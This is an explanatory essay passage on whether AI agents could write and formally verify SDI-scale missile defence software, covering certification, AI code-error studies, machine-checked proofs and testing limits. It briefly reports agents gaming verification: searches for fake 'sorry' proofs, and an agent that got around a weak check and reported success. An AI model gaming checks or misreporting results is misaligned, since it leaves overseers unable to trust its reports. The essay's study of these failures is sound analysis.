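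Neither project put AI-written code into the controls of an airliner. The main standard for such software is DO-178C, which authorities use to certify aircraft. It requires the same evidence whether a person or a machine wrote the code. Engineers must trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. They must also define and follow coding standards, which is why *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models* (2025) compared code from five AI systems with a set of rules for writing safe C++.

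For the most critical programs, the tests must show that every condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose a program fires an interceptor only if the command authority has released its battle group, has not withdrawn the release, and sent the order less than a second ago. The conditions have eight combinations, but four tests are enough. All three conditions hold in one test, and a different one fails in each of the others. Such tests are good at finding a condition that the programmer forgot or got backwards, but a similar rule with 40 conditions would need only 41 tests, which would leave nearly all of its 1.1 trillion combinations untried.

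The standard covers how engineers develop the software because testing alone could never show that it is safe enough. According to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a critical function such as flight control must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing in any hour. If a system runs for *n* hours without failing, engineers can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n* per hour. To show that it meets the one-in-a-billion limit, they would therefore need 3 billion hours without a failure, or roughly 340,000 years.

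*Bounding the Black Box* also reports that no commercial aircraft has crashed because of a failure in software certified under this standard. That record is impressive, but it depends on what counts as a software failure. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, a flight-control program repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. The program worked as specified, but the specification was dangerous. Parnas and Brooks worried most about this kind of mistake, and certification had not prevented it.

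An agent can help with much of the required evidence, but engineers can't just declare its output correct. To skip a check because they trust the tool that produced the code, they must first qualify the tool, which means showing that it is dependable enough to replace the check. This is difficult for a language model, which may give different answers to the same request. Otherwise, they must check the agent's code as thoroughly as a person's. *Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance* (2025) describes such checks on drone software, some of which an automatic tool had generated. The developers tested the software repeatedly to find code that no test had exercised, and checked it mathematically for violations of safety rules.

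In *Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) conclude that code accepted from an AI with minimal review has no path to certification under DO-178C, the aviation software standard, or its equivalents for cars and industrial equipment. They propose a loop in which formal verification guides the model's Java code, and they describe the resulting evidence as a step toward certification. AdaCore, which sells tools for this kind of work, makes the stronger claim in *AI Code Generation for Safety-Critical Software* that combining AI with mathematical proof and requirements tracing makes such code verifiable.

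According to *Bounding the Black Box*, DO-178C also calls for a demonstration that a system will work "under all foreseeable conditions". Engineers have measured the conditions in which airliners have flown for decades, but nobody had measured those of a missile attack.

### How often AI-written code goes wrong

Researchers have mostly compared the mistakes of AI agents and people on GitHub, where programmers share projects and each change is recorded. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues followed pull requests in popular projects for 30 days after merging and looked for later changes that repaired them. They used people and an AI judge to confirm the repairs. A person checked a sample of those the judge had identified and found that 90 per cent were genuine. Within those 30 days, 3.68 per cent of the agents' changes needed a repair, compared with 2.34 per cent of the human ones. Within the same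 projects, the odds of needing a repair were 1.62 times as high for agents' changes, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.10 to 2.39. In about 70 per cent of cases, the agent that made the original change also made the repair.

Two other comparisons favour the agents. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues matched 2,275 merged pull requests from agents with 2,275 from people, and traced later bug fixes to the changes that introduced the bugs. The agents' pull requests were slightly less likely to contain such a change, though most of the differences could have been due to chance. *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers* (2026) found "potential breaking changes", which might stop other code from working, in 3.45 per cent of patches by agents and 7.40 per cent of those by people.

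Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) analysed the same 854,139 lines of code in 88 ways to test whether people modify AI-written code sooner than human code. For Devin, an agent that works with little supervision, 15 of 22 analyses across projects showed that people modified its code sooner. But these analyses treated every line as independent, although lines in the same project tend to change together. After the researchers accounted for this, only 3 of the 22 still showed a difference, no more than chance would produce. Code from agents under closer human supervision generally lasted longer than human code.

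Rahman and colleagues also found that keywords are a poor guide to why someone changed a program. Keyword rules scored 0.38 for agreement with human judgements and AI classifiers scored about 0.7, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This weakens the result from Mazloomzadeh and colleagues, who used words such as "bug" and "fix" to identify repairs. They also found that agents mostly did repetitive, well-structured work. If so, similar error rates would not mean that agents and people are equally good at hard problems.

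Another approach is to scan the code for known kinds of mistake. Liu and colleagues scanned code before and after 302,600 AI-written changes and found 484,366 new issues. Almost nine in ten were "code smells", which make a program harder to maintain but do not necessarily make it fail. About 23 per cent of the issues they tracked remained in the latest version. In one of the more serious cases, an AI assistant changed Intel's depth-camera software by replacing a number with a named constant that it never defined. This caused an error when the program ran, and a person fixed it three weeks later. Liu and colleagues did not measure how often people make such mistakes.

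*What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) compares human-written functions with versions that AI models wrote from descriptions of them, using 787,562 pairs. The AI versions were about half as long. In Python and Java, they had more security problems, and more severe ones, than the human versions. In C, which is common in embedded systems, they had fewer severe memory problems. A newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, attempted 600 tasks from a set that the researchers had chosen because its tasks tended to cause trouble, and scanners found defects in about two thirds of its answers. That rate does not describe ordinary work, and a scanner's warning is not always a real failure.

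Most of the pull requests in these studies date from 2025, and agents have improved a great deal since then. But SDI would have needed agents far better than human programmers. If human programmers would have left about 3,000 errors in Fiala's operational code, as AT&T's experience suggested, an agent that made 1.6 times as many would leave 4,800, and one that made half as many would leave 1,500. Any of these totals could include an error that lets warheads through. The GitHub studies also measure errors that somebody noticed and repaired after the code became part of a project, and SDI would have had no chance for such repairs during a battle.

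### Relying on review and tests

The makers reply that people also write faulty code, and that review and tests catch errors whoever made them. They are right about the first point, and some of the human error rates above are higher than the agents'. There is also evidence that review has some effect. In the projects that Mazloomzadeh and colleagues studied, people rejected about 23 per cent of the agents' pull requests. Not all of those requests were faulty, since Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite another study in which only 36 per cent of rejections reflected a clear failure by the agent.

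But many changes receive little attention from people. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues also cite a finding that 61.4 per cent of agents' pull requests had no recorded human review. More code per engineer makes this worse. If Anthropic's engineers contributed 45 times as much code as in 2024 but spent the same time reading it, each line would get about one forty-fifth of the attention.

A missile defence project could review its code more carefully. If a reviewer reads 200 lines an hour, reading 10 million lines would take 50,000 hours, or about 25 person-years. A project as large as SDI could have afforded to do this several times. Reviewers would probably catch many mistakes like the undefined constant. They would be less likely to notice that two parts of the program, each sensible by itself, fail together when thousands of missiles arrive at once.

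Simulation is better suited to finding failures of that kind, and AI agents have made it more important for ordinary companies too. The Information's *Why AI-Written Software Needs a Flight Simulator* reports growing demand for programs that test AI-written software against network failures, cyberattacks and other problems that people may not think to test. The Eastport Study Group had recommended something similar for SDI, on a much larger scale. Networks fail every day, however, so companies' engineers can check whether the simulated failures resemble real ones, an advantage that SDI lacked.

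## Whether machine-checked proof can now cover software of this size

The proofs Parnas had seen by 1985 were for programs of well under 500 lines. Two years later the largest system in operation with proved code had 4,211 lines, according to IIT Research Institute's *Ada Verification System (AVS) Studies* (1987), a report for the office that managed Ada, the Defense Department's standard programming language. The Fletcher study expected the battle management software to have 10 million lines, about 2,400 times as many.

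The Ada study covered software whose failure could threaten human life or national security. It described proof as the strongest way to gain confidence in such software, but said that very few people knew how to apply it and that the proofs would be about ten times as long as the specification and code combined. The study did not treat automatic programming as a serious alternative, "because of its own immaturity". It also predicted that neither technique was likely to succeed without the other, since both start from a precise description of what a program should do. That prediction has held up well, because the AI systems that now write proofs also write programs.

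### How an AI system proves a program correct

Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, use the word "vericoding" for having a language model write a program together with a proof that it meets a formal specification. The Office of Technology Assessment's launch detector is small enough to show the steps:

1. People write the specification in a language that a proof checker can read. The program must report a launch in a region exactly when the last three scans were all bright.
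2. The model writes the code, which keeps a running count of consecutive bright scans and reports a launch when the count is three or more.
3. The model attempts a proof. It assumes that after some scan the count is at least three exactly when the last three scans were bright, and tries to show that this will still be true after the next scan.
4. The checker rejects the attempt. The count can reach three only if it was at least two before, and the assumption gives no information about a count of two.
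5. The model tries a stronger claim, that the count always equals the number of bright scans since the last dark one. Both numbers start at zero, a bright scan adds one to each, and a dark scan returns both to zero. The checker accepts this, and the specification follows from it.

A claim that stays true at every step, like the one in step 5, is called an invariant. Finding invariants is much of the work in proving a program correct, and in a large program many of them depend on one another.

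Bursuc and colleagues gave each model five attempts on most tasks, returned the checker's error messages after each failure, and let the model change its code to make the proof easier. They also searched the answers for known ways of cheating, such as writing "sorry" in place of a proof in the proof language Lean, which then accepts the statement without proof.

Unlike the assistant that Green and colleagues planned, a language model can try anything, because its proofs are checked afterwards. Failed attempts do no harm as long as the model eventually produces a proof that passes.

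### Why nobody has to read the proof

Parnas expected a proof about SDI's software to be so long that only its author would read it. In Lean, or in Rocq, another widely used system, a finished proof is a series of small steps, each of which must follow one of a fixed set of logical rules. The proof checker, a comparatively small program, tests every step by the same rules, even in a proof of a million lines. *Prediction* (2025) argues that writing proofs is one of the best uses for language models because the checker will reject any invalid steps they produce.

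In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used AI agents to help prove an operating system correct. They did not have to inspect the proof's roughly 1.6 million lines of Rocq, because Rocq checks the proof mechanically. They did have to make sure that the top-level theorem was the one they wanted, which is a much shorter job.

The checker can itself contain a mistake. De Moura (2026), the creator of Lean, reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that AI agents proved very effective at finding vulnerabilities in Lean's checker, and that Lean's developers published two accounts of such bugs in August 2026. Some of these bugs could have let the checker accept a false theorem.

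Since October, Lean has come with four additional checkers. Claude wrote one of them and proved it consistent, under heavy supervision by a human expert. This checker can check all of Lean's main mathematical library in about 100 seconds, and a translation of it into the programming language Rust guards against faults in Lean's compiler. A false proof would now have to pass several programs, some of which share neither code nor compiler. The Eastport Study Group wanted this kind of protection from having different companies write the software for different battle groups, but it is much easier to arrange for a checker than for a missile defence.

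Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, advises readers to run certain tests on AI-generated Lean code before relying on it. The tests can be mechanical, like the search for "sorry", so they don't require anyone to read a million lines.

### From CompCert to programs proved by agents

Two projects showed that people could prove useful software correct by hand. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) gives their dates and the work each took. CompCert, a C compiler dating from 2005, took about 3 person-years and 42,000 lines of Rocq. seL4, a kernel (the core of an operating system), was completed in 2009, and its proof took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines. The kernel has about 10,000 lines of C, so at the same rate a proof for 10 million lines would take 20,000 person-years.

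Language models were poor at proving code correct until recently. In tests for *VERINA* (Ye et al., 2026), OpenAI's o3 wrote correct code for 72.6 per cent of the tasks but found a proof for only 4.9 per cent, with one try at each. Bursuc and colleagues assembled 12,504 specifications and reported much better results in September 2025. Models succeeded on 82 per cent of the tasks in Dafny, 44 per cent in Verus and 27 per cent in Lean. The Dafny and Verus languages have tools that find many proof steps automatically, while in Lean the model has to supply more of them. Most of the tasks asked for a single function.

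Scores since then have depended heavily on the task. In *AxDafny*, Breen, Letson and colleagues (2026) verified 725 of the 782 programs in an older Dafny collection (92.7 per cent). *AlgoVeri* used 77 classical algorithms as tasks, with the same requirements in all three languages, and Gemini 3 Flash, one of Google's smaller models, solved 40.3 per cent of them in Dafny.

A high score can also overstate how much has been proved. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, reproduced an earlier method of generating Dafny programs and found that the verifier accepted 99.1 per cent of its answers to a set of simple problems. But 94.7 per cent of the accepted programs had no "ensures" clause, which states what must be true of the result. For those programs Dafny had proved such things as that the code would finish, but not that its answer was right. The method's standard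 prompt left the clause out, so this was a fault in the measurement more than in the model. This fault does not affect the results from Bursuc and colleagues in the same way, because they supplied the specifications, although they found a handful that a trivial program could satisfy.

By 2026 AI agents were also proving whole programs. *Lean for AI, AI for Lean* (De Moura, 2026) describes how ten agents built a small programming language over a weekend, with about 7,400 lines of Lean and 52 theorems. De Moura wrote none of the code. In *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), agents wrote security software in SPARK, a form of Ada limited to features that a prover can handle. The 1987 study had suggested restricting Ada in this way. The prover verified 49,280 claims about the code.

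The largest effort began with fuzz tests, which feed a program enormous numbers of generated inputs to see whether any makes it crash. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company and its partner Theorem turned existing fuzz tests into theorems. Claude then had to prove that no input up to 64 megabytes would cause a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. It succeeded for 239 entry points in 123 open-source libraries, and the work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

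The proofs came to about 180 million lines, according to a Russian news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). A program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that years of fuzzing had missed. Most of the theorems show only that a program runs without crashing, and such a program can still give wrong answers. Some theorems prove more because the original tests checked more. According to *Pre-QED* (2026), a test that compresses and then decompresses a file becomes a proof that the original file always comes back.

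Kaashoek and Zeldovich proved a stronger theorem about a smaller program, the 6,657-line kernel of xv6, a teaching operating system that was not designed with proof in mind. If a user types a command to print "hello world", the theorem guarantees that the system will print nothing else, apart from a list of permitted errors. To rule out every wrong output, the proof has to cover nearly every part of the kernel. The project took 102 days, including the time spent inventing the method, and uncovered 11 bugs. The two researchers had to plan it in detail, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as the paper.

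Mathematics provides the clearest evidence of how well AI can now find proofs. In 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude, working largely on its own for 11 days, had produced the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Claude proved 29,500 intermediate theorems and wrote 13 million lines of Lean, more than the Fletcher study estimated for the whole battle management program. However, the theorem can be stated in one line, and mathematicians had known a proof since the 1990s.

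### Concurrency, deadlines and damage

The 1987 study called concurrency "one of the most hazardous obstacles" to proof, and the researchers it surveyed agreed that processes should not share variables. xv6 constantly shares memory among eight processor cores. Kaashoek and Zeldovich handled this sharing with a logic of ownership.

Suppose again that two processes share a record of how many interceptors a satellite has left. The proof treats the record as owned by only one process at a time, and a lock in the program passes it from one to the other. Nothing else can change the record while a process owns it, so researchers can check that process's steps as if it were running alone. A general theorem, which they have to prove only once, guarantees that these separate proofs cover every order in which the steps could occur. For two processes of ten steps each, they have to check only 20 steps.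 If the programmer forgets the lock, which would let the program assign one interceptor to two missiles, the proof fails because neither process owns the record.

This answers Parnas's objection for processes that share memory inside one computer. A missile defence would also have to coordinate computers on different satellites, whose messages could arrive late, out of order or not at all.

Deadlines remain a bigger gap. The 1987 study listed timing among its "unresolvable problems", because nobody could verify that a section of code would finish in time. The xv6 theorem does not cover timing either. It only limits what the system may print, so a system that printed nothing would satisfy it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich ruled that out by running xv6. Similarly, a battle management program that never fired would satisfy the rule that no interceptor may launch without authority.

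The proof must show that the program fires by a deadline, not just that it eventually fires. This requires a limit on the number of instructions and a limit on the time each one takes. If assigning interceptors to at most 500 missiles never takes more than 2 million instructions, and no instruction takes more than 100 nanoseconds, the order will be ready within 0.2 seconds. An agent could plausibly prove the first limit from the code. The second depends on the chip, because an instruction may have to wait while other cores use the memory. The formal description of a processor normally specifies what each instruction does but not how long it takes.

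The other problem listed as unresolvable in the study was arithmetic with fractions. A computer rounds one third, so adding it three times may not give exactly 1, and according to the study, there was no way to determine how far off the answer would be. Processors now follow a common standard for rounding, which a proof can take into account. Tracking software would still need a proof of how large the combined effect of thousands of small rounding errors could get, which a proof that the program never crashes does not provide.

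Machine-checked proofs can now cover some hardware failures, but they rest on assumptions that an enemy might violate. The xv6 theorem guarantees that files will be intact after a restart, no matter when the power fails. It assumes that the disk writes each small block either completely or not at all, and that the processor works perfectly until the power goes off. But radiation from a nuclear explosion could change a value in memory while the computer kept running. Engineers could include such faults in the model, but they would still have to decide how many to allow for.

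### Bugs outside the proof

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports a kind of failure that Parnas did not discuss. Fuzz testing of a verified version of zlib, a common compression library, revealed a buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it. The fault was in the Lean runtime, the supporting software that Lean programs need to run. The proof about zlib was correct, but it assumed that the runtime was correct too.

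The tools used to build a new system can contain most of its defects. *TinyMonOS* (2026) describes an operating system that AI wrote along with the assembler, compiler and linker that build it. None of this software was proved correct, and 91 of its 113 defects were in those three tools. An established compiler would have far fewer, because its users have been finding its bugs for decades. But a team that proved only its source code would still rely on every tool that turned that code into machine instructions.

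One reviewer of the 1987 study asked whether a proof should extend to the compiler, and an appendix called it "next to impossible" to prove a large runtime system correct. There are now two ways around this difficulty. CompCert's makers proved the compiler itself correct. Kaashoek and Zeldovich, like Anthropic, proved theorems about the compiled machine instructions, so a compiler mistake that mattered would make the proof fail.

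*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) describes a chain of machine-checked results that runs from an application, through a compiler, to the design of a processor that was then sent for manufacture. One researcher with consumer AI subscriptions directed the agents that built this chain in five weeks.

Every machine-checked proof relies on some components that it does not cover. For Anthropic's proofs, *Pre-QED* lists the formal models of the processor and of Linux, the Rocq checker, and the compiler, operating system and hardware on which Rocq runs. The models can be wrong, and Kaashoek and Zeldovich found a bug in the standard processor model they used. But many projects share these few components, so many people have reason to examine them, and a correction helps every project that uses them. Far fewer people would have been looking for bugs in SDI's own code.

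Other faults survive because nobody specified the property that would have exposed them. *The Prover Is the Judge* describes an encoder that worked for only one of its possible settings, and a transposition in the code that derived encryption keys. Both passed every proof. An agent also got around a weak check and reported success. The project ran 1,600 ordinary tests in addition to the proofs, and the paper attributes the project's reliability to using both.

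### From thousands of lines to ten million

The xv6 kernel is only 1.6 times as long as the longest verified program of 1987. If Anthropic's program of 18,000 instructions had as many instructions per line as xv6, it would have about 14,000 lines, and the 10 million lines of the battle management software would be about 700 times as many. Nobody has proved a single system close to that size.

The human labour needed for a proof has changed far more than the proof's length. The xv6 proof has about 240 lines for each line of the program. At that ratio, 10 million lines would need a proof of 2.4 billion lines, about 13 times what Claude wrote in a few weeks for the open-source libraries. If both xv6 researchers worked full time for 102 days, a program of this size would take about 840 person-years of human labour at their rate, compared with 20,000 at the rate of seL4. SDI could have afforded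 840. Parnas's objection that proofs were too small is now much weaker.

These estimates treat the battle management software as 1,500 separate programs the size of xv6. Joining them would take additional proofs, and agents are weaker at those. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 43 software projects translated into Lean, each made up of several modules. The agents had 90 minutes per project to write both the code and the proofs, for 2,705 specifications in all. The best agent, using GPT-5.5, proved 87.3 per cent of the specifications but completed only 27 of the 43 projects. There were ten projects that no agent completed.

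The agent's failures came in clusters. The unfinished specifications in a project typically depended on a few shared invariants that the agent never found. If the failures had been scattered at random, the agent would have completed almost none of the projects, since the average project had 63 specifications and 0.873 to the 63rd power is about 0.0002. In the comparison runs, the success rate was 83.9 per cent for specifications whose proofs needed no intermediate results and 50.6 per cent for those that needed a chain of four or more. The hardest kind of specification required an output to account for every relevant input. A rule that every detected missile must end up destroyed, assigned or still on the list would be of this kind, and it would involve many parts of the battle management software.

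The time limit was short, and newer models would probably do better. But the test was easier than SDI in some respects. The best agent's typical program had 65 lines, and the collection left out most protocols in which several computers act at the same time. When an algorithm was hard to verify, agents sometimes replaced it with a simpler, slower one that met the same specifications. A missile defence could use the slower algorithm only where it had computing time to spare.

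Loosely connected battle groups would reduce the number of invariants that span the whole system, for the same reason that they would make testing easier. The designers could also prove weaker properties for most of the code. According to an appendix to the 1987 study, proving that a program never does something dangerous usually takes much less work than proving that it always does the right thing. A project could prove that its 10 million lines of code would never crash, much as Anthropic did for the libraries, and prove stronger theorems only for critical parts such as weapons release.

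Each time the program changed, agents would also have to update its proof. Ye and colleagues point out that revising one module can invalidate proofs throughout a project, and their benchmark did not test whether agents could repair them. Agents can redo broken proofs quickly if the old invariants still hold. But if handling a new Soviet missile required a change that broke a shared invariant, the agents would have to find a new one, which is the part of the work they do worst. Until they did, the defence would have to run either the old program, which had a proof but was not written for the new missile, or the new program without a proof.

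## Whether anyone could specify and test software for a battle never fought

Even if agents proved all 10 million lines correct, the proof would show only that the software met its specification. Parnas had argued that nobody knew enough about a Soviet attack to write a specification worth trusting, and a better prover would not supply that knowledge. Testing could supply some of it, but only if the tests resembled the attack.

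### Two rules for firing an interceptor

One sensible rule for a missile defence is that it must never fire at an object it has classified as harmless. A program that never fires satisfies this rule perfectly. The designers therefore need another rule to make the program act, such as assigning an interceptor to every hostile object within ten seconds of detecting it. If *c*(*x*) is the program's classification of an object *x*, and *h*(*x*) is what the object really is, the rules are:

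1. For every object *x*, if the program fires at *x*, then *c*(*x*) = hostile.
2. For every object *x*, if *h*(*x*) = hostile, then the program assigns an interceptor to *x* within ten seconds.

Rule 2 excludes the program that never fires, but it refers to *h*(*x*), which appears nowhere in the code. A prover has only the program and the assumptions people give it, so it cannot establish on its own whether a real object contains a nuclear warhead.

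The designers could replace *h*(*x*) with *c*(*x*) in rule 2, so that the program has to deal only with objects it has classified as hostile. Agents might well prove that a program satisfies this version. But a program that classifies every object as harmless, and so never fires, would also satisfy both rules, as would one that classifies every object as hostile, until it runs out of interceptors.

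They could also keep rule 2 and assume that *c*(*x*) always equals *h*(*x*). The theorem would then be that every warhead gets an interceptor if the program never misclassifies anything. A proof of this could reveal mistakes in the code that assigns interceptors, but it would assume that the program classifies objects correctly, which is the hardest part of the job.

A more informative theorem would start from physical assumptions. The designers might assume that releasing a warhead always jolts the bus by more than a certain amount, that releasing a decoy never does, and that the sensors measure the jolt accurately. Agents could then try to prove from these assumptions and the classification code that *c*(*x*) = *h*(*x*). Engineers could see which assumptions the defence depended on, and could test the sensors on American missiles. But if the enemy's bus fires a small thruster whenever it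 releases a decoy, the assumption about decoys is false, and the program will waste interceptors on decoys even though the proof is correct.

Attempting the proof with a prover can still show the designers what their specification omits. If 1,200 warheads arrive and the defence has 1,000 interceptors, no program can satisfy rule 2. The proof will fail until the designers either assume a smaller attack or specify which warheads to let through. People have to decide whether to protect a city or a missile base.

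### AI that drafts and criticises specifications

An agent could draft rules like these from a sentence in plain English, and might point out the possible shortage of interceptors without being asked. In *Intent Formalization*, Microsoft researcher Lahiri (2026) uses the title phrase to mean translating what a user informally wants into specifications that a machine can check. Lahiri thinks the central difficulty is checking the specification, because there is "no oracle for specification correctness other than the user".

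Examples can reveal some bad specifications. People supply inputs with their correct outputs, and a sound specification accepts them all. A tool then alters the outputs and counts how many the specification rejects, which measures how complete the specification is. In the missile example, the input might be an approaching warhead and the correct output an order to fire. If the tool changes the output to "do nothing", rule 1 accepts that too, so the designers learn that rule 1 is not enough.

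This method has caught a similar mistake that experts missed. GPT-4 wrote a specification for finding the elements that two lists share. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists, and the result to contain no duplicates. Expert reviewers labelled it "strong", but an empty result satisfies it whatever the lists contain. The specification should also have required every shared element to appear in the result.

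Lahiri also describes TiCoder, which writes several candidate programs for one request, looks for inputs on which their outputs differ, and prompts the user for the correct output. In a small study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly rose from 40 to 84 per cent. For the launch detector, TiCoder could help if some candidates restarted the count when jamming blocked a scan and others kept it. It would then prompt the engineer to settle a point that the original request had left open. But if every candidate failed to account for fast rockets, their outputs would match, and TiCoder would not prompt the engineer about the omission.

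AI-written specifications have already been useful for real software. AI-written conditions that a function's result must satisfy caught about one in eight of the bugs in one collection from large Java projects. A system called 3DGen turned the published standards for 20 network formats into formal specifications, and then into programs with proofs. Most other results are for small, self-contained functions, and Lahiri lists concurrency and changing data among the open problems.

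The network formats also had written standards for 3DGen to translate. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (2025) states an assumption behind much of this work, that users accurately describe what they want. SDI's designers could have done that and still failed. They knew that they wanted to destroy warheads and ignore decoys, but they did not know how Soviet decoys would look to their sensors. An agent could have asked them to clarify their request, but they could not have supplied that information.

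### Proofs about the physical world

Some AI safety researchers hope to extend proof from programs to their effects in the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes a framework with three parts. A world model describes how an AI system's surroundings behave, a safety specification describes what the system must achieve or avoid, and a verifier produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may be probabilistic. It resembles the theorem McCarthy wanted for SDI, with a world model in place of his set of environments.

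Three decades earlier, Littlewood and Strigini stated the main objection in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993). They observed that a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, which may differ from the real ones. They expected better techniques to greatly reduce errors in the proofs, but not to remove this mismatch.

The 2024 proposal partly answers this by making the world model deliberately pessimistic. The model should cover every effect that matters to safety and, where feasible, allow for more than designers expect to happen, much as engineers build a bridge to carry twice its expected load.

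McCarthy's set of environments could have included such margins for quantities like the speed of rockets, but not for a trick nobody had thought of, such as the bus with the thruster. Littlewood and Strigini also noted that software has no general equivalent of a bridge's load, so nobody can simply build a program to withstand twice the stress.

Making the model more pessimistic can also make the guarantee impossible. If the model allows decoys that look exactly like warheads to every sensor, no program can shoot at all the warheads and none of the decoys. The designers would learn from the failed proof that they needed better sensors or a more modest goal. But they would be under pressure to exclude such decoys from the model, and the guarantee would then hold only if the enemy had none.

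A probability makes this dependence clearer. If *A* stands for everything that a proof assumes about the world, then

P(defence works) ≥ P(*A*) × P(defence works, given *A*).

A perfect proof makes the last term equal to 1, which leaves P(*A*). If there is a 70 per cent chance that the assumptions about decoys hold, the proof guarantees only a 70 per cent chance that the defence will work. The defence may also work when the assumptions are false, but the proof gives no reason to expect that. Littlewood and Strigini describe cases in which engineers can estimate P(*A*) by testing a system's components, but engineers could not do this for decoys that the Soviet Union had kept secret.

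### How many battles would be enough

Tests can reveal a dangerous mistake even when the program meets its specification, because testers can look at whether the warheads got through. If a defence works in a fraction *R* of battles, its chance of working in *n* independent battles in a row is *R*ⁿ. To show with 95 per cent confidence that *R* is at least 99 per cent, testers need a run of successes so long that a less reliable defence would have at most a 5 per cent chance of achieving it:

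0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1.

That means 299 battles without a failure. The number depends on the reliability they want to show and on how many failures they plan to allow:

| Reliability to show, with 95% confidence | Battles needed with no failures | Battles needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

Testers cannot practically confirm that aircraft software meets its much stricter limits, even by running many copies at once. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing in a ten-hour flight. With 10,000 copies running, testers would wait 114 years on average for one to fail.

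Butler and Finelli of NASA found that testing could be practical for a system that people use rarely and can test quickly. A missile defence might seem to qualify, because it would perhaps fight only once, and one set of computers could run 299 simulated half-hour battles in about six days.

The calculation is valid only if the trials are independent and come from the same range of battles as the real one. Littlewood and Strigini stressed that tests must be statistically representative of actual use, and that nobody knew how to predict a program's reliability in one environment from its reliability in another. SDI could not stage even one realistic battle. If 299 simulated battles all used the same American guess about what Soviet decoys looked like, they would not be independent evidence about decoys, because a wrong guess would affect every battle in the same way.

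Experience with earlier projects adds only a little confidence. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, someone with no other information should put its chance of succeeding again at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). For a contractor whose last five systems all worked, this gives 6/7, or about 86 per cent. The calculation also assumes that the next system resembles the earlier ones, which would be hard to argue for SDI.

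Fiala had hoped that the software would mature through use. Littlewood and Strigini show how slow this can be with figures from testing a military command and control system. After 6,380 units of running time, the estimated average time to the next failure was 289 units. After 74,364 units, nearly 12 times as much running, it was 1,054 units, less than four times as long. Improvement slows because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of operation.

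Littlewood and Strigini suggested designing systems that don't need extremely dependable software. They cite draft guidelines for British nuclear plants, which required separate safety mechanisms and did not allow anyone to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. SDIO's more modest goal of only disrupting an attack would also have lowered the reliability required, perhaps to 90 per cent. Testers could show that level in 29 battles, but the battles would still have to be realistic.

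### Simulated battles and simulated attackers

AI agents could build the simulators much faster than programmers could in 1985, and could also play the enemy in them. Because a simulator creates the warheads and decoys, testers know what every object is and can score each battle automatically.

A simulated attacker that learns from each attempt can find weaknesses that random tests would almost certainly miss. If one random battle in a million exposes a particular weakness, 299 random battles have about a 0.03 per cent chance of exposing it. The simulated attacker might give a light decoy a slightly stronger thruster on each attempt and track the fall in the program's confidence that the decoy was harmless, until the program classified it as a warhead. This partly answers the objection to McCarthy's simulated battles that the Soviet Union would deliberately choose a battle unlike them.

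If the attacker finds a way through, the designers know what to fix. If it finds none, they can't use the formula above, because the attacker did not choose its battles at random. They know only that this attacker failed with the weapons and tactics the simulator allowed, and it could not have discovered a thruster trick if the simulated bus had no thrusters.

Some AI systems now learn their simulators from data. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) surveys 163 works on such models, which predict the consequences of actions, and finds that accurate predictions are not enough to make them safe. Errors in the observations, the model's memory or the way it evaluates plans can also lead to dangerous decisions. A model trained on recordings of rocket launches might predict the next ordinary launch almost perfectly, but it would have to extrapolate to predict a thousand launches amid nuclear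 explosions.

Engineers can check a simulator's realism only against real-world measurements. For SDI, they could have compared simulated launches with the real ones that satellites detected every year, and flown American decoys past American sensors. But they had no measurements of decoys that the Soviet Union was saving for a war, and having AI agents write more simulators would not supply any.

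### Separately written programs with the same mistakes

The Eastport Study Group asked for research on whether separate teams of programmers tend to make the same mistakes. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had already presented results on this question in July 1985, five months before the group's report, and they published the full experiment in 1986. The experiment happened to use a simple missile defence program.

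The technique they tested runs several versions of a program and accepts the answer most of them give. If three versions each fail on one input in a million, and their failures are independent, at least two will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. Butler and Finelli point out that this improvement depends entirely on the failures being independent.

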